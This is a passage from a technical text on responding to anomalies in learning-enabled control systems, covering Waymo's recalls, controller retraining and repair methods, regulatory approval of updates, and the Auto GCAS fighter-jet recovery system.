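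Finally, the company needs spare capacity for events that affect many vehicles at once. If it cannot add agents quickly, it can reduce the number of vehicles that may need them. Zoox wrote in its letter that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. In the example with dark traffic lights, 70 agents could support 490 cars without a queue, so the company would have to withdraw 310 of the 800. It would have to act early, because cars returning to the depot must also cross dark intersections. In December, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, and the city received the most reports during the two hours that followed.

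## Retraining the controller and returning it to service

A safe controller, a driver or a remote operator can get a vehicle through an anomaly, but this does not change the learned controller, so the next vehicle in the same situation will probably make the same mistake. To prevent this, engineers record the event, find its cause, work out what the learned controller should have done, and retrain or repair the controller. They then test the new version for new faults, obtain any approval it needs, release it and monitor it.

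In autumn 2025 Waymo went through these steps because its driverless taxis were passing stopped school buses. American drivers must wait while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, since children may be crossing. Waymo gave the dates in a filing that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

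| Step | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Faulty release in wide use | mid-September |
| First known event | 22 September |
| Engineers find the cause and write a correction | October |
| Decision to deploy the correction | 30 October |
| Release in stages | 5 to 17 November |
| Decision to declare a recall | 2 December |
| Report to the regulator | 10 December |

The last Waymo car received the correction eight weeks after the first known event. The fault came from a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moves them on when they obstruct a bus or another priority vehicle. After the release, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on. The filing does not specify whether the change involved retraining a neural network, but retraining can have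 the same kind of side effect.

### Recording the event

Suppose the example car mistook an obstacle for a shadow, and the decision module stopped it 39 cm short of the obstacle. To learn from this, engineers need the camera images, the estimated state, the learned controller's proposed command, the command the car carried out and the software version, all with matching time stamps. The mistake happened before the switch to the safe controller, so the car has to keep the last several seconds of data in memory at all times. It should also keep recording while the safe controller brakes, because the learned controller's proposals during braking show whether it ever detected the obstacle.

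Recordings that start with an alarm miss failures that don't set one off. For example, a physical trigger would not react to a car passing a school bus on an empty street, because the car is not about to hit anything. Waymo found its first event by monitoring the fleet, and its engineers identified the fault in October while investigating why such events had become more frequent. A single recording can easily look like an isolated mistake, so software that sorts recorded failures into types, such as the 2025 method described earlier, might reveal a pattern sooner.

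### Finding the cause

Retraining helps only if the learned controller caused the failure, which *AutoRepair* simply assumes. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed a way to test this assumption. They start with a component they suspect and look for the parts of its behaviour that caused the failure:

1. They divide the component's inputs and outputs into cells and write its behaviour as a table, with one output for each input cell.
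2. They fill in the table with random outputs and simulate the event again, until they find a table that avoids the failure.
3. They move the entries of this table back towards the original ones, step by step, and keep each step that does not bring the failure back.
4. The entries that still differ are the cause, and their new values are the correction.

If no table works, the cause is probably elsewhere. After 3,838 failed attempts in a row, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than one table in 1,000 would have prevented the failure. The component may still be at fault, because a table that works could exist but be much rarer than that.

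The team tested the method on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak motor has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A trained network failed the task. The team divided position and velocity into 252 cells and the motor command into 20, and found three tables with which the car succeeded.

One of these tables still differed from the network's behaviour in 153 of the 252 cells, which makes it an imprecise diagnosis. A run of 110 steps passes through at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the changes had no effect on the repaired run. The correction also applies to only one starting state, and the method needs a simulator that reproduces the event exactly. Like the grid of simulations described earlier, such a table becomes impractical for systems with many inputs, especially camera images.

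### Working out the correct commands

The network needs examples of what it should have done. For the obstacle that looked like a shadow, a person can easily mark it in the images, but the right command is harder to determine, since the car could have braked earlier or changed lanes. Engineers could use the safe controller's commands as examples, but Phan and colleagues warn that the network would then imitate the safe controller and might perform worse. The car might learn to brake fully for obstacles it could have steered around.

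*AutoRepair* searches for a correction instead. Suppose a car has to stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. The program gives each recorded run a score, called its robustness, which here is the smallest gap between the cars, minus 5 m. A run in which the smallest gap was 3 m scores −2, and any negative score means the run was unsafe.

The program then finds when the violation began and ended. The correction must start no later than the violation, because braking does not help once the car is too close. Each correction consists of a start time, an end time and four values that determine the commands in between. A genetic algorithm searches for corrections that raise the score while changing the original commands as little as possible. It works with 40 candidates over ten generations, simulating the results and repeatedly varying and combining the best candidates. The program replays the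 whole run with the correction, repairs any later violation in the same way and adds the safe run to the training data.

The search is slow because every candidate needs a simulation. It took between 3 and 11 minutes per unsafe run on average, depending on the system. For a cruise controller with 1,800 unsafe runs, this adds up to almost 12 days of computing.

### Retraining without losing earlier skills

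The experiment covered six networks, two each for adaptive cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and a water tank. The researchers recorded 10,000 runs of each network, corrected the unsafe ones and retrained the network. The search usually finds several good corrections for a run, so they compared choosing the one that meets the requirement most narrowly, the one closest to the original commands, and a random one. The table shows the share of safe runs among 1,000 new test runs.

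| Network | Before | Narrowest | Closest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel supply 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel supply 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

Each of the six networks improved with at least one of the three methods, although the gains for the second water tank were small and could be due to chance. But six of the 18 repairs made the system less safe, two with each method. In the worst case, the share of unsafe runs rose from 2.6% to 24%, which engineers would have missed if they had released the retrained network without testing it.

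The researchers suspect poor retraining, among other causes. The same parameters produce all of a network's commands, so training on new examples can also change commands that were already right. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

One remedy is to keep the old examples in the training data. Phan and colleagues started retraining their networks with the examples from the original training and gradually replaced these with new ones. The networks changed more stably than when retraining started from an empty collection.

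Engineers can also change only the part that failed, as in the 2026 work on logic-gate controllers described earlier. This avoids retraining the whole controller, but it works only if they chose that type of controller from the start. Even a small patch can take the plant into states it never reached before, so the patched controller still needs testing.

### How many miles a test needs

Engineers should first check that the new version handles the recorded event. They can simulate the event with the obstacle in other positions and in different light, so that the network does not pass by memorising one recording. They then repeat all the tests that the old version passed. These tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for. After changing how the controller predicts traffic, for example, engineers might not think to test how it responds to a stopped school bus.

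Ordinary driving can reveal faults that nobody expected, but it takes a long time. If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles, the fleet has to drive so far that a rate of one per million would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no failure:

e^(−m/1,000,000) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05) × 1,000,000 ≈ 3.0 million miles.

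With one failure along the way, the distance rises to 4.7 million miles, and with two it rises to 6.3 million. The example car would need ten years of non-stop driving at 15 m/s to cover three million miles. According to NHTSA (2025), Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so its fleet would cover three million in a week and a half.

However, the fleet drives those miles on public roads, mostly after the release. Stricter limits also take much longer to demonstrate. The fleet would need 300 million miles, or almost three years, to demonstrate a limit of one failure per 100 million miles. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with each new version, because miles driven with the old one do not show how the new one behaves.

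The calculation also treats all miles as equal. Waymo knew of 12 citations that resulted from the school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, so the known rate was about 0.8 citations per million miles. On these figures, the faulty software would have met a limit of one failure per million miles, because few of those miles involve a stopped school bus.

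A rate per encounter is more informative. By the same formula, if the cars encountered 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, engineers could be 95% confident that the cars pass fewer than one in 1,000. Engineers can also stage such encounters on a test track or in simulation before the release.

### Who approves an update

US regulators do not have to approve new driving software before its release. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve vehicle systems in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet NHTSA's standards, and the agency investigates incidents afterwards. A committee at Waymo decided to deploy the school-bus correction.

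The word "recall" is misleading here because no car had to return to a workshop and the fleet had the correction before Waymo declared the recall. In an earlier recall, for software that could let cars hit chains and gates, Waymo had updated all affected cars by 26 December 2024 but reported the recall on 12 May 2025 (NHTSA, 2025). Updating the cars first lets Waymo deploy corrections quickly, but no outsider checks them beforehand.

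The rules are stricter where an authority approves each type of car before it goes on sale, as in the European Union. There, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects the approval and, if it does, to have the approval extended before releasing the update.

Medical devices in the United States also need authorisation before sale, and a significant change to their software normally needs a new application. This would make regular retraining slow. Since the end of 2022, US law has therefore let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. The plan has three parts:

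- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make,
- the methods it will use to develop, test and release them,
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises a manufacturer's plan for changing a device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The maker of an insulin pump might plan to retrain the dosing network on new patient data and release the result only if it does at least as well as the old version on a fixed set of tests. The plan would not let the maker extend a pump for adults to children, because that changes the device's intended use. It also cannot cover a repair that nobody foresaw, which the device may need after an anomaly.

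### What happened after the school-bus correction

Waymo released the correction in stages over 12 days. A staged release can limit the harm from a new fault because only part of the fleet has the new version at first. It works better for frequent faults than for rare ones. At the known rate of the school-bus fault, a tenth of the fleet would have taken about six weeks to receive one citation.

Austin's school district listed at least five violations that happened after Waymo had assured it that the correction was in place, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating the fleet.

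The inquiry has not yet established why. The correction may have been incomplete, or the cars may pass school buses for several reasons. Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and November 2025. If any happened before the August release, that release cannot be the only cause. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in one Austin case, a remote operator had helped the car before it passed the bus. Correcting the software's predictions would not prevent that. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is separately examining a case from January 2026 and similar ones in Austin.

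Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. In autumn 2025 its cars averaged 1.5 violations a week in Austin alone, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). At that rate, the chance of two school weeks without a violation is e^(−3), or 5%, and the chance of several months without one is negligible. This assumes that schools still report violations as carefully as before and that the cars still drive near them at the same hours. Even if both assumptions hold, the citations did not stop until about four months after the fleet received the correction.

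### Narrowing the operating domain until a fix is ready

While engineers work on a correction, the operator can keep its vehicles out of situations where the fault appears. School buses run at known times, so Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it fixed the problem. The violations continued, and on 1 December the district published videos of them after its 20th citation of the school year.

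CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California in April and May 2026. Waymo paused its freeway rides, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms that the fix was still in development and that Waymo was restricting freeway driving in the meantime.

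Banning the cars from construction zones would not have been enough, because the fault was that the cars did not recognise those zones. An operator has to choose a boundary that the vehicle can identify reliably, even if that excludes many roads where it would have driven safely. The vehicle can identify a freeway from its map, but a construction zone may have appeared overnight and not be on the map yet.

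The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

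*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo is still offering rides on city streets and testing on freeways with staff behind the wheel. Waymo had allowed freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, so most areas are unaffected, but Philip Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), says the loss of airport trips will hurt.

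Narrowing the domain gave Waymo time to work on the fault, but the return in July came too early. The California ban will last until the company shows that its corrections work, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. As with the school buses, the number of such encounters would be a better basis for this decision than the number of miles driven.

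### Retraining while the safe controller drives

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the network online, while the safe controller is running the system, and then returns control to the network.

While the safe controller drives, the network continues to propose commands, but they do not reach the plant. At each step, a program simulates what the proposed command would have done and gives it a reward:

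- a large negative number if the command meets the switching condition,
- otherwise a score for performance.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the network to earn higher rewards. For a small simulated rover that had to reach a target between obstacles, the penalty was −20,000 and the reward for arriving was 10,000. On all other steps, the rover lost 1 point plus 20 points for each metre between it and the target, which favours short routes.

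The penalty was essential in Phan and colleagues' experiments on a simulated pendulum. They compared it with the more obvious method of replacing each unrecoverable command with the safe controller's command and training the network on the substitute. They used two learning algorithms, trained each controller for a million steps, and then started the finished controllers from the same 1,000 random states. The controllers trained with penalties issued no unrecoverable commands in runs of 500 steps, while those trained on substitutes issued one in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Using random safe commands as substitutes did not work either. A likely reason is that a network trained only on substitutes gets no information about the consequences of its own bad commands.

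The decision module can use one of two tests to decide when to return control:

1. It simulates the plant under the retrained controller for the next T steps and returns control if no command would meet the switching condition.
2. It measures the distance from the present state to the nearest state in which the learned controller would trigger a switch, and returns control if this distance exceeds a margin ε.

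Suppose the example car has stopped 39 cm from the obstacle and its learned controller still commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The decision module would allow the first five commands, because the car could still stop in time after each, and block the sixth. If the module checked only one step ahead before returning control, the car would creep forward, brake and creep forward again until it had covered the 39 cm. A test with T = 10 keeps the safe controller in charge.

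The rover used the second kind of test. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the safe controller took over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The learned controller regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away, so it could not trigger another switch for at least four steps. These tests only prevent frequent switching and do not affect safety, because the decision module still checks every command after returning control.

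In 10,000 runs, the rover's safe controller had to take over in 456. That controller drove for about 71,000 steps in total, and the network received one update per step. The table compares the network before and after these updates in 1,000 runs from the same starting states, without a safe controller.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Out of time | 35 | 22 |
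| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Three million additional steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates came from situations where the network had made mistakes. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. The rover still needs its decision module, since eight failures remained.

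For a simulated artificial pancreas, the team deliberately stopped the network's training early, which left it easy to improve. Of the first 400 runs, 250 led to a switch to the safe controller and to retraining, and the next 9,600 had no switches. In a separate test, the original network issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The safe controller turned the pump off, which protects the patient from low glucose but, as explained earlier, is not safe for long.

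During online retraining, the program calculates rewards with a model of the plant. If an error in that model caused the anomaly, the network learns from wrong examples. Nobody tests the new version for lost skills before it takes control, so the whole safety case depends on the decision module and the safe controller. If each vehicle retrains itself, the fleet ends up with many versions, and one vehicle's failure-free miles provide little evidence about the others. Engineers can avoid these problems by applying the same reward rule offline to recordings from the whole fleet and testing a single new version before release.

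## Combining the three responses

During an anomaly, a system may be able to hand control to either a fallback controller or a person, so designers have to decide which comes first. Retraining comes later and depends on what the system records during the anomaly.

### Possible orders of response

A system can ask the person first and act automatically only if no answer comes. UN Regulation No. 157 requires this of cars that let the driver look away. This approach uses human judgement when there is time for it, and a missed alarm does not by itself cause a crash. However, each alarm interrupts the driver, and the car uses up distance while it waits for an answer, so it may have to brake harder.

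A system can also respond automatically first and consult a person afterwards. Motional's robotaxis stop before they request advice. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, in which the safe controller keeps control until a release condition is met, such as a human operator assessing the problem and handing control back. The person doesn't have to respond quickly, but the vehicle needs a safe place to wait.

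In a third arrangement, the person stays in control, and the system overrides them only at the last moment when the plant can still recover. It must then act forcefully, and there is no time for a second attempt.

Real systems can mix these orders. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the F-35 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system prompts the pilot, takes control if the pilot doesn't respond, and then returns control to the pilot.

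### How Auto GCAS predicts a recovery

That system is a version of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in May 2016. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

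Auto GCAS works like a Simplex architecture with the pilot in place of the learned controller. On the F-16, its safe controller has a single manoeuvre: roll the wings level, then pull up at 5 g. The system repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now.
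3. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, to which it adds a safety buffer.
4. If the path clears the terrain, the pilot keeps control. If not, the system starts the manoeuvre and ends it as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

Nobody has to compute the recoverable region in advance, because the system only checks whether the present state belongs to it.

Suppose an aircraft dives at 250 m/s at an angle γ of 60 degrees, so that it loses 217 m of height a second. If the roll takes 1 s, it costs 217 m. At constant speed v, the pull-up then costs

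(v²/g) × ln((5 − cos γ)/(5 − 1)) = 750 m,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft must therefore start the manoeuvre at least 967 m above flat ground.

### Avoiding nuisance activations

Starting the recovery much earlier would be safer but would annoy pilots, who often fly low on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues explain that an activation counts as nuisance-free if an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study of when pilots do this, they flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. They also rated the timing and their anxiety. From the results, engineers concluded that an activation is nuisance-free if it comes less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment.

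In the example, 1.5 s corresponds to 325 m of height, so the system should act between 1,292 m and 967 m. All errors in the map, the navigation data and the predicted path have to fit within this window. A pilot who needs 2 s to react would have to hear a warning earlier, at 1,400 m, when an alert pilot would not yet have pulled up. An automatic recovery can start later because it needs no reaction time.

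The developers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Auto GCAS therefore does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn it off. If so, ranking collision prevention last may save more aircraft than ranking it first, because pilots would be more likely to leave the system on.

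Another way to reduce nuisance activations is to give the safe controller more manoeuvres. A related system for preventing mid-air collisions considers nine. The system can then wait until only one of them would still work, but it has to predict more paths.

According to Air Combat Command, the test programme recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. If these recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 550 fails. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates more broadly that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The remaining 2% may include cases where it is switched off or its own safeguards prevent it from acting.

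### The 2016 recovery and the record since

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates the recovery to 5 May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the dive a cockpit voice called out "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The unconscious student could not respond to either warning, but Auto GCAS did not need a response and began the recovery. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. The aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

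Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the system also saved an F-22 pilot in June 2020, who is not included in the F-16 figures. These counts are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway.

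The US Navy has so far relied on warnings in its F/A-18 Super Hornets and EA-18G Growlers, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) explains. In October 2024, a Growler flew into terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both people on board. The Navy had not released its investigation when Aviation Week published *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides*, so it is unclear whether an automatic recovery would have saved them. The Navy now plans to install Auto GCAS on both types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

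Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* states that the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It would therefore probably not avoid a new mast missing from the database. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS disappeared at night. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that its mission computer had malfunctioned and the pilot could not determine his altitude. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) points out that Auto GCAS uses data from that computer, so it could not have acted if the computer had failed. A single fault can therefore disable both the pilot's instruments and Auto GCAS.

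### When asking a person first costs no safety

Asking a person first does not weaken the safety guarantee if two conditions hold:

- The decision module keeps testing every command while it waits for an answer, and can still switch to the safe controller before the state leaves the recoverable region.
- Once the person takes over, their commands have to pass the same test.

The proof for the Simplex architecture puts no condition on the commands that the decision module tests, so it applies no matter who proposes them. The system can therefore wait indefinitely for a person to respond, as long as the assumptions about the model, the sensors and the timing still hold.

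The first condition fails if the car gives its driver 10 s to respond and suspends its own test until then. If the driver doesn't respond and a stationary obstacle is 60 m ahead, the example car hits it after 4 s at its full speed of 15 m/s. The deadline therefore has to depend on the state of the car, and a fixed countdown can only serve as an additional limit.

Suppose the second condition fails because the decision module stops testing commands as soon as the driver takes the wheel. The driver takes over 30 m from the obstacle, holds the speed for another second while looking around, and then brakes fully. The car hits the obstacle at 31 km/h. If the module had kept testing the driver's commands, it would have braked 24 m from the obstacle and stopped the car in time.

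Auto GCAS only partly meets the second condition. It tests the effect of the pilot's commands throughout the flight, but the pilot can override the recovery, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

### When the person sees a danger that the monitor cannot

Pilots have this override because the monitor can be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that makes Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system checks its subsystems to prevent this, but if those checks fail, the only remaining protection is a pilot who can see the ground and override the maneuver.

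The driver and the decision module often don't conflict. If the driver of the example car sees a child about to run into the road and brakes, the decision module allows this because braking keeps the car in the recoverable region. The test becomes a problem when it forbids what the driver wants to do. Suppose the car is 24 m from a stationary obstacle and a lorry is approaching too fast from behind. The driver wants to keep up speed and swerve onto the hard shoulder. The decision module, whose safe set covers only the obstacle ahead, brakes instead, and the lorry hits the car.

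A monitor can sometimes detect that its own guarantee no longer applies. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes provably correct monitors that connect a verified model to the running system, and a method that steers the system back towards safety when it leaves the conditions the model describes well. Such a monitor could detect weak brakes from the car's motion, but not the lorry if the model does not represent traffic behind the car.

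An override lets a person correct the monitor's errors, but it also lets them introduce their own. If both kinds of error have equally serious consequences, an override helps only if the people who use it are right more often than the monitor. That is doubtful for a disoriented pilot, who may be sure that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving. A sensible compromise is to require an action that a startled person would not perform by accident, such as holding down a separate switch. Engineers should also examine every override, because it may reveal a danger, such as the lorry, that they need to account for in the safe set.

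### One alarm with 2 seconds left and with 12

Suppose the example car drives itself at 15 m/s while its driver reads. A low sun on a wet road makes the camera images unlike the training data, and the anomaly detector raises an alarm. A separate LiDAR sensor reports a stationary lorry in the lane, to which the learned controller has not reacted. The car could then follow this procedure:

1. Test every proposed command, whoever it comes from, and brake fully if it would take the car out of the recoverable region. This test continues during all the other steps.
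2. Calculate the time left, (d − 22.5)/15 seconds at a distance of d metres. If the distance measurement is unreliable, assume that little time is left.
3. If the time left is shorter than the driver's time budget, begin a gentle stop immediately. Alert the driver as well, and accept any command that passes the test.
4. If there is enough time, send a takeover request. If the driver has not responded by the end of the time budget, begin a gentle stop.
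5. Once the car has stopped, ask the driver or a remote operator how to continue.
6. Save the recording, whether or not the alarm turns out to be false.

For a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 s, the rule by Liang and colleagues gives a time budget of 9.07 s. The table compares the same alarm at two distances. The gentle stops leave 2 m between the car and the lorry.

| | 2 s left (52.5 m away) | 12 s left (202.5 m away) |
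|---|---|---|
| Full braking by the safe controller | Available, at 24 m at the latest | Available, at 24 m at the latest |
| Gentle stop | Starts immediately, at 2.2 m/s² | Starts after 9.07 s without a response, at 1.7 m/s² |
| Driver | About 35% would respond in time | Nearly all would respond in time |
| Remote operator | Only after the car has stopped | Could advise if the answer comes within seconds |

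The driver figures use the log-normal distribution from the section on handovers, which implies that only about one driver in 2,000 would take longer than 12 s. However, this tail is the least certain part of the distribution, and a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all.

With 2 s left, the learned controller could continue to 24 m before the car brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping gently from 52.5 m is more comfortable and gives traffic behind more time to react, but it also slows the car when the alarm is false.

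With 12 s left, the car can gain time by slowing down while it waits. If it brakes at 1 m/s² to 10 m/s and then holds that speed, it will have 18 s left instead of 12 when the alarm sounds. But these figures apply only to the lorry. If the glare also hides the lane markings, the car may leave its lane much sooner, and the decision module needs a separate test for that.

In both cases the car saves the retraining data described earlier and the result of each test. With 2 s left, the gentle stop may prevent the learned controller from ever triggering the switching condition. Engineers then need the controller's recorded proposals to find out whether it would have braked for the lorry in time. If not, they can use the event as a negative example. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, used this approach to train a simulated car to turn left across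 oncoming traffic, penalising it each time its emergency brake activated.

With 12 s left, the driver may change lanes, which gives engineers an example of a better response than stopping. They should check the lane change before using it for training, because a hurried driver may have cut in front of someone. The car should record when the takeover request began and when the driver first steered or braked, so that engineers can improve the time budget. An early takeover makes the learned controller harder to judge, because its later proposals respond to a situation the driver has already changed. Engineers can simulate the event from just before the takeover to see what the controller would have done.

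### The responses compared

The switch and the handover deal with the present event, while retraining can only help with later ones.

| | Switch to the safe controller | Hand over to a person | Retrain offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Milliseconds to a few control steps | Seconds for a driver; seconds to minutes for a remote operator | Days to months |
| Proof or preparation | A proved safe controller, a recoverable region, an accurate model and reliable sensors | Early detection, a clear alarm, and a driver fit to drive or enough remote staff | Good recordings, a diagnosis, tests for new faults and any approval required |
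| Main failure | One of the proof's assumptions is false, for example because a sensor misses an obstacle | The person responds too late or misjudges the situation | The fault remains or a new one appears |
| Cost of a false alarm | Unnecessary braking or an interrupted task; users may turn the system off | An interruption; the person may ignore the next alarm | Staff time to sort the recordings |
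| What it leaves unsolved | The task may remain unfinished, and the learned controller keeps its fault | Other vehicles can make the same mistake | It cannot help during the event or prepare for failures nobody has foreseen |
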